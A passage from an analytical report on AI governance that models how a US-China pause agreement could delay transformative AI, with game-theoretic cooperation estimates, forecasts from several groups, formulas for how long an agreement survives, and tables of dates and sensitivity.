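| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
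| Unanswered cheating pays 3.6 instead of 3.2 | About 7 |
| Unanswered cheating pays more than 3.9 | No agreement |
| The leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff at full speed takes 36 months | 19.1 |

(The rows for 3.6 and 3.9 apply Gan's formula to payoffs that Gan did not test.)

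Halving the cost of monitoring helps the most. The example then stops at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. A race from that point would reach TED-AI at about month 36, doubling the original example's gain. Research on cheaper inspection could therefore delay TAI by more than many of the disputed assumptions about takeoff change its estimated date.

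An agreement can be hard to sustain when the danger is very high as well as when it is low. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the game. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering that the follower has cheated. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Six months of safety research reduce the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible again, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost at once.

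The example also assumes that falling behind is a disaster in itself. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that stays halted for all 36 months still reaches TED-AI first, so the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if the two governments cared only about who gets there first. A temporary lead matters if a country can use it before either side reaches TED-AI, for example to attack the other's computer networks.

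### When the rivals are more alike

China might come to depend less on American ideas. If it stays six months behind but gets 41% of its progress from the leader instead of 81%, its catch-up time at the start of the pause is 7.6 months, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. If China had as much compute as the US and no help from American ideas, it would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would then be possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could at least begin if that cost were halved.

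American efforts to block distillation could therefore give the US more time to react or less. Halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 if China's own research is unchanged. But if Chinese developers respond by improving their own research enough to keep up, the US has less time to react than before.

If two countries are equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so how long an agreement lasts depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement holds. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes the whole 18-month takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

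Plan A would deliberately bring the United States and China closer together in AI capability. It requires companies to publish their research and lets others catch up, partly so that no company or government gains too much power. By 2035, several countries would have AI at the same level. Gan's model suggests that an agreement between equals would be harder to maintain than one with a clear leader.

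Slower growth in compute would help. The compute figures that Davidson used for the plan imply roughly one doubling a year after 2033, half as fast as in Gan's example. In the version with a clear leader, that would move the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to a little over three years. The planned pause is five years long, so it would still need cheaper monitoring or some other reason to comply. (Gan's numbers describe countries that stop at the Automated Coder and not at TED-AI, so this is only a rough guide.)

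### Where the official talks stood in late 2026

The US and China have started talking about AI, but neither government has proposed a pause. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. In China's account of the summit, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said they could continue that dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

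Both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical. They provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese statement calls the talks the AI dialogue. The American one calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology.

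None of these commitments limits training, chips or the speed of development, so they do not directly change the date of TAI, but they could make a later agreement more likely. MIRI's staged plan also begins with measures to build confidence and transparency, and an incident channel would fit there. Kokotajlo has much more intensive contact in mind, with hundreds of officials on each side talking constantly, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War.

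The 5–20% estimate dates from July, before the summit. The talks are a reason to raise it a little, since two governments that discuss AI regularly can negotiate faster in a crisis. But the equipment they would need to check each other's data centres does not exist yet. If it takes one or two years to develop, a treaty signed in early 2027 would have to rely on cruder inspections until 2028 or 2029.

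## Combining the inputs into a range of dates

If governments wait for better inspection equipment before they sign a treaty, developers may reach the milestone first, in which case the treaty would not delay it. If governments sign in time, the delay depends mostly on how long the treaty lasts. The short calculation below illustrates both cases with dates. It uses round numbers, and several of them are guesses.

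### The inputs

The milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that fully automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, the version of Kokotajlo's simulation that extrapolates coding uplift gives a 10% chance of reaching it by April 2027, 50% by November 2028 and 90% by September 2036. This report uses those dates as the early, middle and late cases for development with no deliberate slowdown.

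TED-AI is closer than the Superhuman AI Researcher to what most people mean by transformative AI, but using it instead would hardly change the middle case. Kokotajlo's overall August medians were December 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and November 2028 for TED-AI, which, as a reader pointed out, is the wrong order. If the step between them takes years, as Tadepalli thinks it could, the dates below would be later by that many years.

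The group's November forecast moves the milestone into 2027. That revision relies heavily on a disputed reading of one company's data, so we include it later, as a variation.

For the race, suppose that rivalry makes development 20% faster from January 2027. Pooling a country's chips might eventually do more than that, but it would take months to organise. China follows at a fixed lag of six months:

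US arrival in a race = January 2027 + (time remaining without a slowdown) / 1.2

Chinese arrival in a race = US arrival + 6 months

In the middle case, transformative AI is 22 months away without a slowdown. The race shortens that to 18.3 months, so the US reaches transformative AI in July 2028 and China in January 2029.

For the pause, suppose that an agreement takes effect in January 2028 and both countries plan to keep it for ten years. Compute and algorithms stop improving while it holds. The two countries race until it starts and race again when it ends, so

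arrival with a pause = start of the pause + time it holds + development time remaining

The last term is the time a racing developer would still have needed in January 2028 to reach the milestone, which is 6.3 months in the middle case. In the early case, a racing developer reaches the milestone in March 2027, before the agreement exists, so the pause does not change that date.

### How long a ten-year pause holds

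Let h be the yearly collapse rate and L the planned length in years. If h never changes, the chance that the agreement is still in force after t years is e^(−ht). This gives

chance of lasting the full term = e^(−hL)

average time it holds = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The second formula comes from adding up the chance of survival at every moment between the start and the planned end.

| Yearly collapse rate | Chance of lasting ten years | Average time it holds |
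|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 9.1 years |
| 5% | 61% | 7.9 years |
| 6.3% (implied by Plan A's estimate) | 53% | 7.4 years |
| 10% | 37% | 6.3 years |
| 20% | 14% | 4.3 years |

Each year added to a planned pause adds less than a year to its average length, because the pause may end early. If the rate of ending early, h, is 10% a year, doubling the planned length from 10 to 20 years adds only 2.3 years to the average. However long the planned pause, the average cannot exceed 1/h, which is ten years at this rate.

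The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. If most of the risk came early, for instance when a new president took office, a pause with the same chance of lasting ten years would have a shorter average length. If compute grew during the pause, the risk might rise over time because catch-up times would shrink.

### The dates

| Case | No deliberate slowdown | Race | Pause that lasts ten years | Pause, average at 5% a year | Pause, average at 10% a year |
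|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | April 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Middle | November 2028 | July 2028 | July 2038 | May 2036 | November 2034 |
| Late | September 2036 | January 2035 | January 2045 | December 2042 | May 2041 |

The race makes the middle case four months earlier, while the pause delays it by almost eight years on average, even with a 5% chance each year that the pause collapses.

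Three cases are too few to show the shape of the distribution. Linear interpolation between the three race dates gives a 34% chance that a racing developer reaches the milestone before January 2028. These runs form a first hump in 2027, which the pause does not change. In the other 66% of runs, development waits until the agreement ends. The agreement lasts the full ten years in 61% of those, so a second hump begins in January 2038, with roughly a 10% chance that the milestone is reached in the first half of that year.

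Between the humps, the milestone arrives only if the agreement collapses early, which adds about 17 percentage points to the probability of arrival over ten years. The overall median falls in this gap, in the second half of 2037, but the chance of arrival during 2037 is only about 2%. The median is therefore a poor single forecast of the arrival date under a pause.

### Why both scenarios need the same draw

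Nobody knows how hard it is to automate AI research, but the difficulty is the same whether or not governments sign a treaty. Each run of a simulation should therefore draw one value for the difficulty, use it to calculate both the race date and the pause date, and record the difference between them.

Drawing the inputs separately for each scenario would repeat niplav's independence error, this time between scenarios instead of countries. A pause run in which transformative AI is easy to build would often be compared with a race run in which it is hard. The 34% of pause runs that finish before 2028 would finish earlier than a separately drawn race run 83% of the time, so in at least 28% of the comparisons the pause would seem to bring AI forward, which is impossible in this calculation.

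With a shared draw, the difference between the scenarios can be much better known than either date. Whenever the agreement starts in time, the delay equals the time it holds, whether the race would have ended in 2028 or 2035. Somebody who is unsure of the race date by eight years can still work out the average delay:

average delay = chance that the agreement starts in time × average time it holds = 0.66 × 7.9 ≈ 5.2 years

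The difficulty of the technology still affects the first factor, but it has dropped out of the second. (It comes back in if compute grows during the pause, because hard worlds leave more work that the extra chips can speed up.)

The race and the pause should share the same draw for difficulty, but each should have its own path of investment, because a ten-year pause would presumably put many investors off buying chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, lets users change an assumption or a policy and rerun the same simulated economy. Investment in its runs responds to economic growth and, in an optional part of the model, to what investors believe more compute will achieve. *GATE* cannot simulate the race itself, because a single planner chooses investment for the whole economy.

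Inputs can also be correlated within a scenario. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) treats the METR report on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A simulation that extends to TED-AI should therefore pair early automation with a fast takeoff more often than chance would. Independent draws would produce too many worlds in which AI automates research in 2027 and then takes years to get much further.

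### Whose forecast to start from

The three starting dates come from one forecaster's inputs, and other people's dates are decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. The term here means a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

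The 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that transformative AI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the probability of arrival by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the median is around 2057.

One way to combine this with Kokotajlo's forecast is to average the medians, November 2028 and 2057, which gives 2043. Another is to average the two probabilities that AI will have arrived by each year. That average reaches 50% in about 2036. Averaging probabilities is better here because 2043 is not especially likely under either forecast, and the averaged probabilities still show that AI may well arrive before 2030 or after 2050.

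The AI Futures Project combines its own methods in this way. Each author gives a weight to each of the three ways of dating the Automated Coder (Kokotajlo gave the uplift method 49.9%), and the group mixes the resulting distributions. It keeps the authors' forecasts separate. One reader complained, asking why Kokotajlo and Lifland had not persuaded each other, while another found it informative that people with similar evidence still disagreed. The second reader is right for a calculation like this one, because a merged forecast would hide how much the answer depends on which forecaster one believes.

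Equal weights are not obviously fair either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Cutting the expert panel's weight from a half to a quarter moves the combined median from 2036 to about 2031. I would not cut the weight much further on this evidence, because it covers a single 18-month period, and a group that underestimated progress then may still be right about obstacles in the 2030s.

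The November revision by Lifland and colleagues points in the opposite direction, but it relies on METR's work at Anthropic, which is uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure a guess.

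If the share is 80%, the interval puts AI's own contribution between 1.4 and 2.3, with a central estimate of 1.7. Keeping 1.9 but lowering the guessed share to 50% also gives 1.4, so that change lowers the estimate as much as moving from the center of the statistical interval to its lower end.

Tadepalli thinks the share is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of an older model. By his calculation, this means AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast, far below the factor of seven he had used in an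 earlier analysis. The survey covers OpenAI, not Anthropic, but the objection is strong enough to keep the November date as a variation.

Forecasters also allow for mistakes they cannot identify. An earlier simulation by the AI Futures Project gave December 2028 for an AI slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 because he distrusted the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In August, Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly for the same reason. He also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his runs, in case real research has delays that the simulation leaves out. Adjustments like these mostly move the late end of the range later and hardly affect the median.

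### Which inputs move the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. The early end of the forecast range approximates the November revision by assuming a 60% chance that a racing developer reaches the milestone before January 2028. The late end uses the expert panel's dates.

| Input | Range | Middle race date | Average delay from the pause |
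|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 5 to 20 years | No change | 2.9 to 8.3 years |
| Forecast without a slowdown | November revision to expert panel | 2027 to 2052 | 3.1 to 7.8 years |
| Start of the agreement | July 2027 to January 2030 | No change | 6.4 to 3.2 years |
| Collapse rate | 2% to 20% a year | No change | 6.0 to 2.9 years |
| Compute during the pause | Frozen to doubling every year | No change | 5.2 to 3.3 years |
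| Speed-up from racing | None to 50% | November to March 2028 | 5.6 to 4.6 years |
| China's lag | 3 to 12 months | No change | No change |

The race date depends almost entirely on the forecast. Even a 50% speed-up moves it by only eight months, from November 2028 to March 2028, while the choice of forecaster moves it by 25 years. The delay depends mainly on the agreement. Its planned length has the largest effect in the table, but governments choose that length, so the largest uncertainties about the delay are the forecast, the start date and the collapse rate. The start date and collapse rate have such similar effects that slightly different ranges would reverse their order.

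China's lag has no effect because the US reaches transformative AI first in every run and both countries obey the agreement until it ends. If only the US paused, the lag would be one of the most important inputs.

A similar exercise with Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation of coding uplift shows how much each input affects the forecast. Raising the uplift required for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the value used in the full simulation, delays the forecast date by three and a half months. Shortening the doubling time from five months to three and a half brings it forward by six months. Lowering the assumed value of today's uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays it by almost a year, and a company could measure today's uplift now.

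An input that has a large effect on the forecast may also be a bad input. One parameter moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR objects that this parameter describes a trend in time horizons, and that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value. More time-horizon data would not help much. METR suggests relying on more direct measures, such as uplift.

Changing one input at a time misses how the inputs interact. In the middle case, letting compute grow during the pause can bring the milestone forward by at most 6.3 months, because only that much development time remains. In the late case, seven years of work remain. If compute doubles every year and Gan's exponent of one half still applies, research restarts 32 times as fast after a full ten-year pause, and the milestone arrives in 2038 instead of January 2045, more than six years earlier.

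The effect of the start date depends even more sharply on the forecast. In the middle case, an agreement that starts in June 2028 delays the milestone by almost eight years on average, but one that starts in August 2028 doesn't delay it at all. If racing made development 90% faster instead of 20%, the milestone would arrive in December 2027 in the middle case, and an agreement planned for January would start a few weeks too late. The averages in the table smooth out these jumps, but only one of the runs will happen. If the November forecast is roughly right, starting an agreement a few months earlier could therefore add more delay than planning for it to last years longer.
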